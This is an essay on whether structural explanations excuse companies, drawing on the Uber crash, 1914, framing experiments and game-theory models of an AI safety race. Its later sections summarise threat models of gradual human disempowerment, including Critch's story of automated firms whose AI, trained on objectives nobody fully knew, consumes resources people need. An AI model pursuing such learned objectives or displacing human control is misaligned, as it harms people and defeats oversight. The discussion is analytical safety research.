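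Elish's idea is itself a structural explanation, since it traces the misplaced blame partly to how people design systems and divide up the work. Here the structural explanation gives grounds for blaming the company. Focusing on the individual who made the last mistake, a habit Zwetsloot and Dafoe had criticised, protects the company.

Their account of the crash is less useful for accountability than the NTSB's. It mentions the engineers and the chief executive but not Vasquez, the missing second operator or Arizona's lax rules. It explains that people at Uber made a dangerous choice under pressure, but not how many safer options the company had.

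The aftermath supports the structural reply, which holds that punishing one actor often leaves a risk unchanged. Arizona stopped Uber's tests, but when the NTSB published its report, any other developer could still test there just as Uber had. Pennsylvania changed the conditions for every developer. In July 2018 its transport department issued guidance, strongly influenced by the crash, that asked companies testing above 25 mph to put two people in the car or give a single operator extra training. Permits were voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state got one and used two people. This shows that modest rules can accompany a change in practice across a whole group of competitors, though not that Pennsylvania's roads became safer.

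### The railway timetables of 1914

The other example Zwetsloot and Dafoe used was the railway theory of the First World War, which holds that armies depended on interlocking schedules, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The best-known version is *War by Timetable* (1969) by the British historian A. J. P. Taylor. He argued that statesmen had hoped to deter one another by threatening to mobilise, then found that their plans did not allow them to stop.

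Germany was the extreme case. Its war plan sent most of the army through Belgium against France, even if the quarrel was with Russia. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east instead. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

By that evening, the railway plans did limit what the Kaiser could do. But the army had created this limit itself in 1913, when it stopped updating its alternative plan for a campaign in the east. The limit may also have been weaker than Moltke claimed. Hermann von Staabs, a general who had run the army's railway section, published a book after the war to show that he could have moved much of the army east.

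Uber's one-second delay raises the same problem on a much smaller scale. When the delay began, nobody at Uber could save Herzberg, but people at Uber had already decided what the car would do at that moment. Structural accounts often describe the point at which the actors have no choices left. To find out who is to blame, we have to look further back, at the people who removed those choices.

### Did Europe slide into war?

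The dispute over who caused the war of 1914 involved money and national reputation from the beginning. In Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles (1919), the victors made Germany accept responsibility, together with its allies, for the war's loss and damage. The German foreign ministry set up a section to contest this and paid for research and a journal that challenged German guilt. David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister for the second half of the war, wrote in his 1930s memoirs that the nations had slithered into it. His phrase became the standard image of a war that nobody had chosen.

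Critics of AI companies make a similar complaint about talk of an arms race. The German ministry's campaign shows that a government can promote a structural explanation for its own benefit, but historians had to use the archives to settle whether the explanation was true.

Fritz Fischer, a historian in Hamburg, disputed the comfortable version in *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961), published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*. He drew attention to a September 1914 memorandum in which the German chancellor's office set out plans for annexations and economic control of much of Europe. He argued that Germany's leaders had knowingly risked a general war, above all when they promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support in July 1914. In a second book, in 1969, he argued that they had been planning for war since a meeting in December 1912.

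His opponents replied that the memorandum was written after the fighting had begun, so it could not prove what the leaders had wanted in July. Many historians also doubt that the 1912 meeting decided anything. The dispute became so heated that in 1964 the West German government withdrew its funding for Fischer's lecture tour of the United States.

Fischer explained German policy partly by the structural incentives of landowners and industrialists, who hoped that expansion abroad would hold back the socialists at home. He still held the leaders responsible for what they did.

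The American political scientist Keir Lieber brought the debate closer to the kind of theory that Zwetsloot and Dafoe were using. Scholars of international relations had long treated 1914 as the model of a war caused by fear and by a mistaken belief that military technology favoured the attacker. In *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), Lieber argued that newer research on German records contradicted this. He held that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, expected it to be long and bloody, and were not driven to attack by fear that their enemies would move first. Jack Snyder, whose work Lieber had criticised, replied in 2008 that Germany's worries about its future security still explained a good deal.

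If Lieber is right, 1914 is a poor illustration of the avalanche, because a different decision in Berlin would have greatly reduced the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged the dispute over the railways, but they also wrote that many people see the war as largely the result of defensive decisions and uncertainty, a view Lieber had disputed twelve years earlier.

*The Sleepwalkers* (2012), by Christopher Clark, an Australian historian at Cambridge, reopened the question of blame. Clark spread responsibility across several capitals, paid unusually close attention to Serbia, Russia and France, and called the outbreak of war in 1914 "a tragedy, not a crime". The book sold very well in Germany. The historian Volker Ullrich complained in the newspaper *Die Zeit* that everyone was once again said to have slithered into war, and Heinrich August Winkler accused the book's admirers of wanting to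 be rid of German guilt. John Röhl, a biographer of the Kaiser, thought that Clark had played down the evidence of German intentions.

Clark warned against structural explanations. He wrote that lists of remote causes, such as nationalism and the alliance system, turn politicians into mere instruments of forces beyond their control. He described his own story as "saturated with agency" and wrote that there was a smoking gun in the hands of every major character. His book excuses Germany only if a reader assumes that blame shared among several governments leaves each with very little.

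Fischer and Lieber concluded that one government was chiefly to blame, and Clark concluded that several were. Only the strictest version of the timetable story, in which train schedules left nobody a choice, leaves nobody at fault, and that version has the weakest support. In the Tempe crash, too, the more closely investigators looked at the pressures and procedures, the more decisions they found that somebody could be blamed for.

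Zwetsloot and Dafoe chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases are not evidence of how often one actor's restraint would make no difference. Neither case is much like a race among a handful of AI developers. Uber's decisions endangered people on particular roads, where a state could stop the tests with one order, while the governments of 1914 had no authority above them.

Clark's critics worried more about what the German public would take from *The Sleepwalkers* than about what he had written, and they inferred the public's reading from the book's sales and reviews. Nobody had tested whether readers blamed Germany less after finishing it.

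## Does naming a structure instead of an actor change how people assign blame?

The complaint about wording assumes that leaving out an actor reduces blame. Researchers have tested this in studies of restaurant fires, police shootings, biased hiring and television news about poverty. The experiments on wording mostly support it, though the effects are modest. There is much less evidence that blame also falls when a description replaces the actor with a structure.

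### Who ignited the napkin?

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave each of 236 Stanford students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. In both, Mrs Smith stands up after dinner and her napkin lands on a candle. In the agentive version, which makes her the subject of the verbs, she ignites the napkin, topples the candle and overturns the table. In the non-agentive version, the napkin ignites, the candle topples and the table overturns. The wording is otherwise nearly identical.

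Students who read the agentive version rated Mrs Smith's blame at 4.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.0 for the other students. They also wanted her to pay $935 of the restaurant's $1,500 costs, while the other students wanted her to pay $689. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

In a second experiment, 179 students also learned how much blame an independent panel had given Mrs Smith. Students who read the agentive version still said she should pay more, $731 on average against $578. But the panel's rating had a much larger effect than the wording. On average, students said she should pay $426 when the panel had assigned her low blame and $974 when it had assigned her high blame.

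The third experiment used an event that most people already knew about, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. The 589 online participants divided the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Those who read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" assigned 39 per cent to him and 34 per cent to chance, while those who read that the bodice tore assigned 30 per cent to him and 43 per cent to chance. Watching a video of the incident did not change the effect.

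The wording did not change how much participants thought CBS, the broadcaster, should pay. This is weak evidence about companies, because both accounts described only Timberlake's actions and not any decision by CBS.

In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the first two experiments in English with a large American sample and got the same pattern. Croatian students who read the story in Croatian blamed Mrs Smith slightly more in the agentive version, but didn't ask her for more money. Posavec, in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, then tested other accidents in Croatian and found the effect on blame in only some of them.

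Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether wording affects blame or blame affects wording. Fausey and Boroditsky studied trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Courts convicted in 77 per cent of the cases whose records contained "burned it" and 57 per cent of those with "it burned". But people may have used the more direct phrase about defendants who looked guilty. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports this explanation, since people who watched an event and thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to describe it with agentive verbs.

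Fausey and Boroditsky also acknowledged that readers may treat a writer's choice of words as a hint about what happened. "The napkin ignited" could suggest that the writer thinks Mrs Smith was unlucky. A reader who blames her less for that reason is drawing a sensible conclusion from poor evidence. So would a reader who is told that "competitive dynamics" led to an unsafe product and infers that the company had little choice.

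### Officer-involved shootings

Police departments have press offices, so their case is closer to an AI company's than Mrs Smith's is. In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) studied American television news from 2013 to 2019. They found wording that obscured who had killed the victim in 35.6 per cent of stories about police killings and 28.8 per cent of stories about killings by civilians. The civilian figure includes only cases with an identified suspect.

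To test whether this matters, they showed 2,402 American adults a short news story based on a real police killing. The headline said that a police officer killed a man, that a man was killed by a police officer, that a man was killed in an officer-involved shooting, or that a man died in one. The last two versions don't identify who fired.

These two headlines reduced the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, or 13 per cent. Support for penalties from the police department fell by 7 per cent and support for legal penalties by 8 per cent. The passive headline that still named the officer made no significant difference, so the drop in blame came from leaving him out of the sentence. Critics of structural language who concentrate on grammar may therefore be focusing on the wrong feature.

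Moreno-Medina and colleagues also varied one fact, whether the dead man "was reportedly armed". Mentioning a weapon reduced the responsibility people assigned to the officer by 13 per cent too, but it reduced support for the two kinds of penalty by 19 and 22 per cent. This fact therefore affected support for punishment more than twice as much as the wording did, which fits with the panel's influence on the Stanford students.

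When participants retold the story in their own words at the end of the survey, many also copied the sentence structure they had read. Of those who had read the direct version, 92 per cent said explicitly that an officer had shot or killed the man, 16 percentage points more than among those who had read that he "died".

Much of the vague language probably began with the police. Moreno-Medina and colleagues compared official statements from six departments with television coverage of the same shootings and found that vaguer statements went with vaguer coverage. They found little sign that the politics of viewers or station owners explained the vagueness. If technology reporters rely on company announcements in the same way, a company that leaves itself out of its own statement may also be left out of the news coverage.

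However, none of the four headlines about the man's death gave a structural explanation, such as training, staffing or department policy. The experiment therefore shows the effect of leaving out the actor, but not of adding a structural cause.

### When an algorithm discriminates

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, changed the source of the discrimination rather than the wording. In most of their eight studies, some participants read about a company that hired almost no women as software engineers because the human resources specialist who first screened applications had marked women down. Others read the same story with a self-learning algorithm in place of the specialist.

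In the main test, 770 Americans rated their outrage at the discrimination from 0 to 100. Outrage averaged 73 when a human had discriminated and 61 when an algorithm had. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, and that difference statistically accounted for the whole gap. A first sample of 240 people had not shown a significant difference, so Bigman and colleagues registered a plan to recruit more. They found the gap in five other studies, including one with about 1,500 people in Britain, though the size of the gap varied a lot.

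The accountability objection is about companies, though, and here the results are less consistent. Another study asked 458 participants how outraged they were at a company, first when they learned how it screened job applicants and again after they learned that the screening was discriminatory. At first, outrage was higher at the company that used an algorithm than at the one that used a human screener, 24 points versus 11, because many people dislike software judging job applicants. After participants learned about the discrimination, the scores were 65 and 60, which is not a significant difference. Outrage rose less at the company that used an algorithm, but it did not end up lower.

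When participants compared two discriminating companies side by side, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly, 54 against 60. Companies benefited most from using an algorithm in the study of legal liability. Its 225 participants, all men, rated the company's liability at 49 if an algorithm had discriminated and 67 if a person had. But they had read that the lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice. It is reasonable to doubt that software intends anything, so they may have been applying the legal test correctly. American employment law also covers practices with unintentional discriminatory effects, which the study did not test.

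A further study tested how people react when they learn who made the algorithm. Participants who read that its developer was a company run by men, with a reputation for hostility to women, were as outraged as those who read about a human culprit, with averages of 5.83 and 5.85 on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.52 without any information about the developer, and 4.96 when the developer was a company founded by women that paid both sexes equally. Participants readily took the developer into account once they were told about it. They also gave it credit for a good reputation, which would be a mistake if a well-regarded developer had tested its product carelessly.

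Among 155 employees of Norwegian financial technology companies, the difference between outrage at the human and outrage at the algorithm was larger for those who said they knew more about AI.

People may not generally excuse algorithms. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported four studies with 1,252 participants, who saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than humans who did the same thing. This conference poster gives less detail than the earlier paper, but Bigman worked on both.

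### Television news and the poor

The most cited experiments on structural framing predate all of these and had the opposite results. In the 1980s, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar compared two styles of television news. Episodic reports follow particular people and events, such as a family that has lost its home. Thematic reports describe trends, policies and background. The FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares them to a telephoto lens and a wide-angle lens.

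For *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, Iyengar recruited people in Suffolk County, New York, to fill in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime or terrorism. He distinguished responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. For example, a skier may start an avalanche that the highway authority has a duty to guard against. Iyengar's *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) brought this research together and also covered unemployment and the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales by the Reagan administration.

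According to Springer and Harwood's (2023) summary of the results, viewers of thematic reports traced problems to failed government programmes, the political climate or economic conditions. Viewers of reports about particular poor people were more likely to hold the poor responsible for their poverty. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) concluded from this that viewers seldom connected national problems with what political leaders had done or failed to do, because television depended heavily on episodic reports.

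In Iyengar's experiments, powerful people escaped blame when a report focused on individuals. The simple version of the objection predicts the opposite, that they escape blame when a report describes broader conditions. A report about one worker who lost her job to a chatbot might lead viewers to ask why she hadn't retrained, whereas a report about a wave of such losses might lead them to ask what the government was doing about it.

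But the individuals in episodic reports about poverty were poor people, not executives. People might blame the company more after seeing a close-up of its chief executive approving the dismissals than after any report on economic trends. The thematic reports also spread responsibility across very different things. Officials can lose their jobs over a failed government programme, but nobody can sue "economic conditions" or vote them out. Iyengar's result shows that a wider view can move blame from the weak towards the powerful, but not that the blame always reaches someone who can be held accountable.

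### Carbon footprints

Industries may have noticed how useful the narrow view can be. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein made this argument in a 2022 paper, *The i-frame and the s-frame*. The i-frame treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, to be solved by helping people choose better, while the s-frame concerns the system of rules, taxes and institutions in which they choose. They argued that companies opposed to new rules have promoted the i-frame, and that behavioural scientists, including themselves, had unintentionally helped. One of their examples was the oil company BP, which popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint and offered a calculator to measure it.

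The argument depends on the claim that individual solutions reduce support for systemic ones. Loewenstein had already found evidence of this with David Hagmann and Emily Ho in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019). People were less willing to support a carbon tax when they also had the option of a policy that enrolled households in green energy by default. Hagmann and his colleagues thought the milder policy gave people false hope of a painless solution. Telling participants how little it would achieve helped restore support for the tax.

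Defenders of such policies, including Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who had helped to make "nudges" popular, replied that governments can use them alongside taxes and mandates. The finding about false hope partly supports this view, because it suggests that honest information about a small measure can stop it from displacing a large one. It is also easier to show that BP promoted a calculator than that the calculator delayed a law.

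Chater and Loewenstein argue that industry pays to promote explanations that focus on individuals, which complicates the view that structural language mainly serves industry. But the AI industry has used both kinds of explanation, focusing on individuals in its disclaimers to chatbot users and on structure in its talk of a race with China.

### Jobs "lost to AI"

When a company announces that AI has made some of its staff redundant, it leaves out who made the decision and makes the software appear responsible. Software can take over a task, but a manager has to decide to cut jobs instead of retraining people, reducing hours or letting numbers fall as staff leave. The manager may have few options. A translation agency whose clients have moved to cheap machine translation may have to shrink or close, while a profitable company usually has more options.

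Some companies have linked layoffs to AI and then given a different reason. In October 2025, Amazon said it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs. The head of human resources wrote to staff that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and that the company needed to be leaner. A few days later, the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not "even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed them to the company's culture. Many readers of the first message would have blamed AI for a decision to cut layers of management.

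Other companies cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan reported in Harvard Business Review in January 2026 on a survey of about 1,000 executives. Some 60 per cent said their organisations had already reduced staff in anticipation of AI, but only 2 per cent reported large cuts because of AI they were using. The survey relied on executives' own accounts, but if it is roughly right, many of these job losses happened because managers chose to act on their expectations of future software.

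The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025, its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again.

Official-looking totals can hide these differences. American employers announced about 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and attributed about 55,000 of them to AI, according to the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That count includes jobs that software had taken over, along with any cuts for which AI was just the most flattering explanation.

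### A direct test

None of the experiments described here compared a structural account of an AI harm with an account that names the company. The Stanford and police experiments removed an actor without offering another cause, Bigman and colleagues replaced one culprit with another, and Iyengar's thematic reports mixed government policy with economic trends.

A layoff would be a good subject for the missing comparison. Every participant would read the same facts about a company that had dismissed 500 people, followed by one of four summaries:

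- The company's executives dismissed 500 people and gave their work to AI.
- Five hundred jobs were lost to AI.
- Competition in the industry led to the loss of 500 jobs to AI.
- Under pressure from competitors, the company's executives dismissed 500 people and gave their work to AI.

Giving everyone the same facts would make it harder for the wording to act as a hint about what happened. Participants would then rate separately how much blame the company and the government deserve, and say how much the company should pay the workers and whether they support a rule for all employers. The Super Bowl experiment made people divide 100 per cent of the blame, so any blame they gave to chance left less for the people involved. Separate ratings would let participants blame the company fully and still want to change the conditions around it.

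Because the wording effects in the earlier experiments were small, researchers would need about 400 people for each summary, or 1,600 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. They could repeat the design with an AI developer that shortened its safety tests because a rival was about to release a product, and ask about support for regulation.

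If the accountability objection is right, readers will blame the company less after the third summary than after the first. The structural reply is about causes, but its defenders would hope that the third and fourth summaries increase support for a general rule. Both predictions could be right. The most informative comparison would be between the first summary and the fourth, which mentions the pressure but keeps the executives in the sentence. If readers blame the company equally in both, any drop in blame after the third comes from leaving the company out, not from the structural explanation itself. The police experiment makes this outcome plausible, because the passive headline that still named the officer did not significantly reduce how responsible participants held him.

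## Why do well-meant decisions fail under competition?

The structural reply claims that replacing one actor often leaves a risk unchanged, and experiments on how readers assign blame cannot test that claim. In its strongest form, the reply does not assume that anyone is malicious or foolish. Suppose the head of every AI company wants safe systems, knows that haste makes them less safe, and would slow down if the others did. All of them may still hurry, because each expects to fall behind by waiting. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, to work out when this happens and what would stop it.

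### The race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

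A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, or e. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount increases its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the races the team would have won anyway, which is one in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(e × n), and teams take full precautions if this is 1 or more.

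If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. Extra rivals make a team less likely to win, so it worries less about the disaster it would cause if it won, while its gain from cutting corners stays the same. Halving the enmity, e, removes the risk with two teams but leaves it at 60 per cent with five.

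Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams learn how capable they are, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions.

Nobody in this model wants a disaster, but every team knows the odds. In the five-team race, each team chooses a safety level that gives it a four-in-five chance of causing a disaster if it wins, which lawyers would call reckless. Enmity works like part of the leaders' situation, but it is also their own attitude. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing it by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Leaders who refuse to try any of these add to the pressure they complain about.

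### One careful team

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a team that takes full precautions whatever its rivals do, but the result follows from their assumptions. In the table, µ is still 1, and e is still 1 for the other teams. Those teams don't know anyone's capability and adjust to the careful team as best they can.

| Number of teams | Risk of disaster if all of them race | Risk if one always takes full precautions |
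|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% |

When one of two teams is careful, the other faces less pressure, so it raises its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.8 and still wins two races out of three. With five teams, the other four still compete with one another, so the careful team almost never wins and the risk hardly falls.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption that one actor's restraint changes little is therefore wrong in a race between two and nearly right in a race among five. Brennan and colleagues named six leading AI companies, enough that one company's restraint would change little in this model. The exact figures depend on µ and e, and nobody has measured either for real companies.

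### Why customers and courts don't stop the race

Drug companies also profit from being early, but they don't generally race to sell untested medicines. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that this is because customers, courts and regulators in established industries make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them, which limits how far competition can reduce safety.

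Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI, thought that the usual pressures on companies to make safe products were weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, and its developer may not know how safe it is either. Much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers, such as a defendant whom a biased risk-assessment tool rates as dangerous. A catastrophe might cause more damage than the company could pay for, so the company has little reason to care about damage beyond that amount. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a developer that disliked their rules could move to another country.

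Being careful takes money and time, because a company has to pay for testing, delay some products and abandon others. If its rivals don't do the same, it may lose customers, data and researchers to them. Askell and colleagues described this as a collective action problem and set out the choice facing two companies in a table of payoffs.

### Two labs and a penalty

Suppose each of two labs, A and B, can develop its next system either carefully or quickly. The payoffs below are invented and stand for profit and reputation.

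| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Going fast is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

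Suppose that A appoints a chief executive who will be careful no matter what. B gets 3 if it is careful and 4 if it goes fast, so it still goes fast. A gets 1, and its investors look for a new chief executive. Shaming B's managers into resigning would achieve nothing if their successors cared about the same payoffs. Trust would not help either, because A gets 1 more by going fast even if it is certain that B will be careful.

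A penalty helps. Suppose a lab that goes fast can expect to lose 2, for instance because it has a one in five chance of paying 10 in fines or damages. Going fast now brings 2 if the rival is careful and 0 if the rival goes fast too, while being careful still brings 3 if the rival is careful and 1 if it goes fast. Both labs choose to be careful, whoever runs them and whatever they think of each other. Each gets 3, instead of the 2 it would get if both went fast without a penalty, and neither pays the penalty.

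Like the legal liability that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed, the penalty is a structural remedy, but it works only if courts or regulators hold particular companies to account. Someone who accepts the structural reply for this reason should therefore want guilty companies to be penalized. If they never are, the expected penalty falls to zero and both labs go fast again. Armstrong and colleagues' race model has no such penalty, though a reader in the LessWrong thread *AI arms race* suggested that Armstrong add a government regulator.

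The example also offers a way to check a company's excuse. A lab caught in a prisoner's dilemma is better off with a penalty that applies to everyone, so it has a reason to ask for one. The calls for a slowdown that AI executives made in 2026 can be read this way. If a lab says that competition leaves it no choice but also lobbies against any binding rule, it may be hoping to win the race. It could also have innocent reasons to oppose a rule. Askell and colleagues warned that badly designed regulation can increase risk, and a national rule might not bind a foreign rival.

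### When trust is enough

In another version of the game, the labs get 5 each instead of 3 if both are careful, perhaps because customers will pay more for reliable AI when the whole industry is trustworthy. The other payoffs stay the same.

If B is careful, A now gets 5 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A still does better by going fast, getting 2 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A's best choice depends on the probability p that B will be careful. Being careful is worth 5p + 1 × (1 − p) to A, and going fast is worth 4p + 2 × (1 − p), so being careful is better when p is more than one half.

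Here, if A convinces B that it will be careful, B will also choose to be careful, because that gives it 5 instead of 4. A lab that trusts the other doesn't need the threat of a penalty to be careful. But with an expected penalty of 0.5 for going fast, each lab would need to be only one-quarter confident that the other will be careful, rather than one-half.

"The structure forced me" is a fairly good explanation in a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab that slows down alone loses and changes nothing. It is much weaker in a stag hunt, where each lab would rather slow down if its rival did too. There, a lab that goes fast can only say that it didn't trust its rival, so it is fair to ask how it tried to find out what the rival would do and whether it gave the rival any reason to trust it. The strength of the excuse therefore depends on which game the labs are playing, and a company that offers it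 should be able to explain why it thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

The payoffs can also change. Askell and colleagues listed five things that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to a number in the example: more trust (p), a larger reward when both labs are careful, a smaller loss for a careful lab whose rival goes fast, a smaller gain for a lab that goes fast alone, and a worse result when both go fast. Customers who pay extra for safety increase the payoffs for being careful, while fines and lawsuits reduce the payoffs for going fast.

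Labs also compete repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that goes fast gains 1 immediately, but it loses 1 in every later round if its rival then goes fast too and stays fast. Askell and colleagues noted that repeated games are generally easier to solve for this reason. However, labs must be able to see how careful their rivals are. This need not conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because they studied information about capability. Publishing safety test results may slow a race, even if publishing performance scores would speed it up.

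A collective action problem can also arise from mistaken beliefs. Askell and colleagues treated companies as if they cared only about profit, though they found this implausible and warned that the assumption could be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, executives who keep hearing that every rival will cut corners have a reason to cut corners first. Repeating that a race is inevitable can therefore help cause one, and people who raise the accountability objection are right to worry about this even when the speaker is sincere.

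Industries sometimes try to solve the problem themselves. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, and the chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. Researchers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggested that this may be because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose meaningful sanctions, whereas Responsible Care lacks such monitoring and sanctions.

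### Processes that carry on whoever takes part

Some writers go further and describe processes that tend to continue whichever agents carry out the steps. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, called these "robust agent-agnostic processes" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He compared them to a group walking to a restaurant. People swap places at the front, and if one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. To stop one person from going to the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else.

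Critch's main example is a story in which companies use AI to automate management. Those that automate less fall behind, so the rest follow, until a network of companies trades and builds with almost no human workers. Governments can't keep track of what the companies are doing, and the goods are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case against the companies. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch also varies who does what, but each version ends the same way. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks adapt and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries give way.

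Critch wrote the ending into every version of the story, so the versions don't show that it is hard to avoid. The story also depends on earlier decisions. If the companies' software served its owners faithfully, it's hard to see why the owners would let it use up their drinking water. In the story, people trained the software to be productive without knowing exactly what objectives it had learned, and then gave it control.

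Critch did not use the idea to excuse anyone. He explained the same catastrophe both as the work of many agents, each playing a significant part, and as the result of competitive pressure that gradually excludes humans from control. He thought both explanations could be true, just as a chemist and a biologist can each correctly describe the human body, and that people should try both to give the agents better aims and to reduce the pressure. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped him with the concept, commented under the name tkgilbert that it explains outcomes by roles and by the structure of the market, such as whether there are monopolies, unions or captured regulators. Governments can change these conditions.

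*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and others, extends the argument beyond the economy. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to take part. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles better, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want. Even if no AI system rebels or deceives anyone, decision-makers who keep humans involved will lose out to those who don't. The effects also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

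This claim is larger than Armstrong and colleagues' and much harder to test. Political scientists have noticed something similar in states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes. Governments there often seem less responsive to their citizens, though researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. An oil state still needs some of its people, so the comparison can't show what would happen to a government that needed almost none of them.

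In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives only his own views, Dean Ball described the same pressure inside a single firm. Ball leads OpenAI's strategic futures team and used to advise the White House on AI. He imagined a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and makes better products than its competitors can with human help. If people only slow the company down, its managers have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". If this happens everywhere, the market may come to serve machines as much as it serves people. Ball's "silent consensus" is the widespread but mostly unspoken expectation that humans will lose control in this way.

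Ball wants to prevent this outcome. But his example includes managers, owners and competitors, and leaves out the developer that built the AI and sold it to them. A developer can decide how much human supervision its product requires, so a full account of how the managers gave up control would include the developer.

In an earlier article, as summarised by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, Ball argued that no "we" decides where AI is going, because nobody governs the world as a whole. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), he called the possible loss of ordinary people's power "a structural problem". He also wanted institutions to make an AI system's high-stakes actions traceable to a responsible person or organisation. The two ideas are compatible, because if people can trace harm to a company, a court can penalise it, and the penalty changes other companies' incentives.

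### Unequal players who help to write the rules

The two labs in the payoff example are equally strong and cannot change the rules. Leading AI companies differ from them in both respects.

In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1, a leader accepts a 90 per cent risk of disaster when its lead is 0.1 and a 20 per cent risk when its lead is 0.8. A company with a comfortable lead therefore has much less of an excuse than one with a rival just behind it, which is why it matters that Anthropic's revised 2026 policy took account of its lead over competitors. But companies don't always know how far ahead they are, and each has an interest in describing the race as close.

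Greater inequality could make the race safer but its result worse. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. A company that dominated such an economy would face little competitive pressure, but citizens would also have little power to make it behave well.

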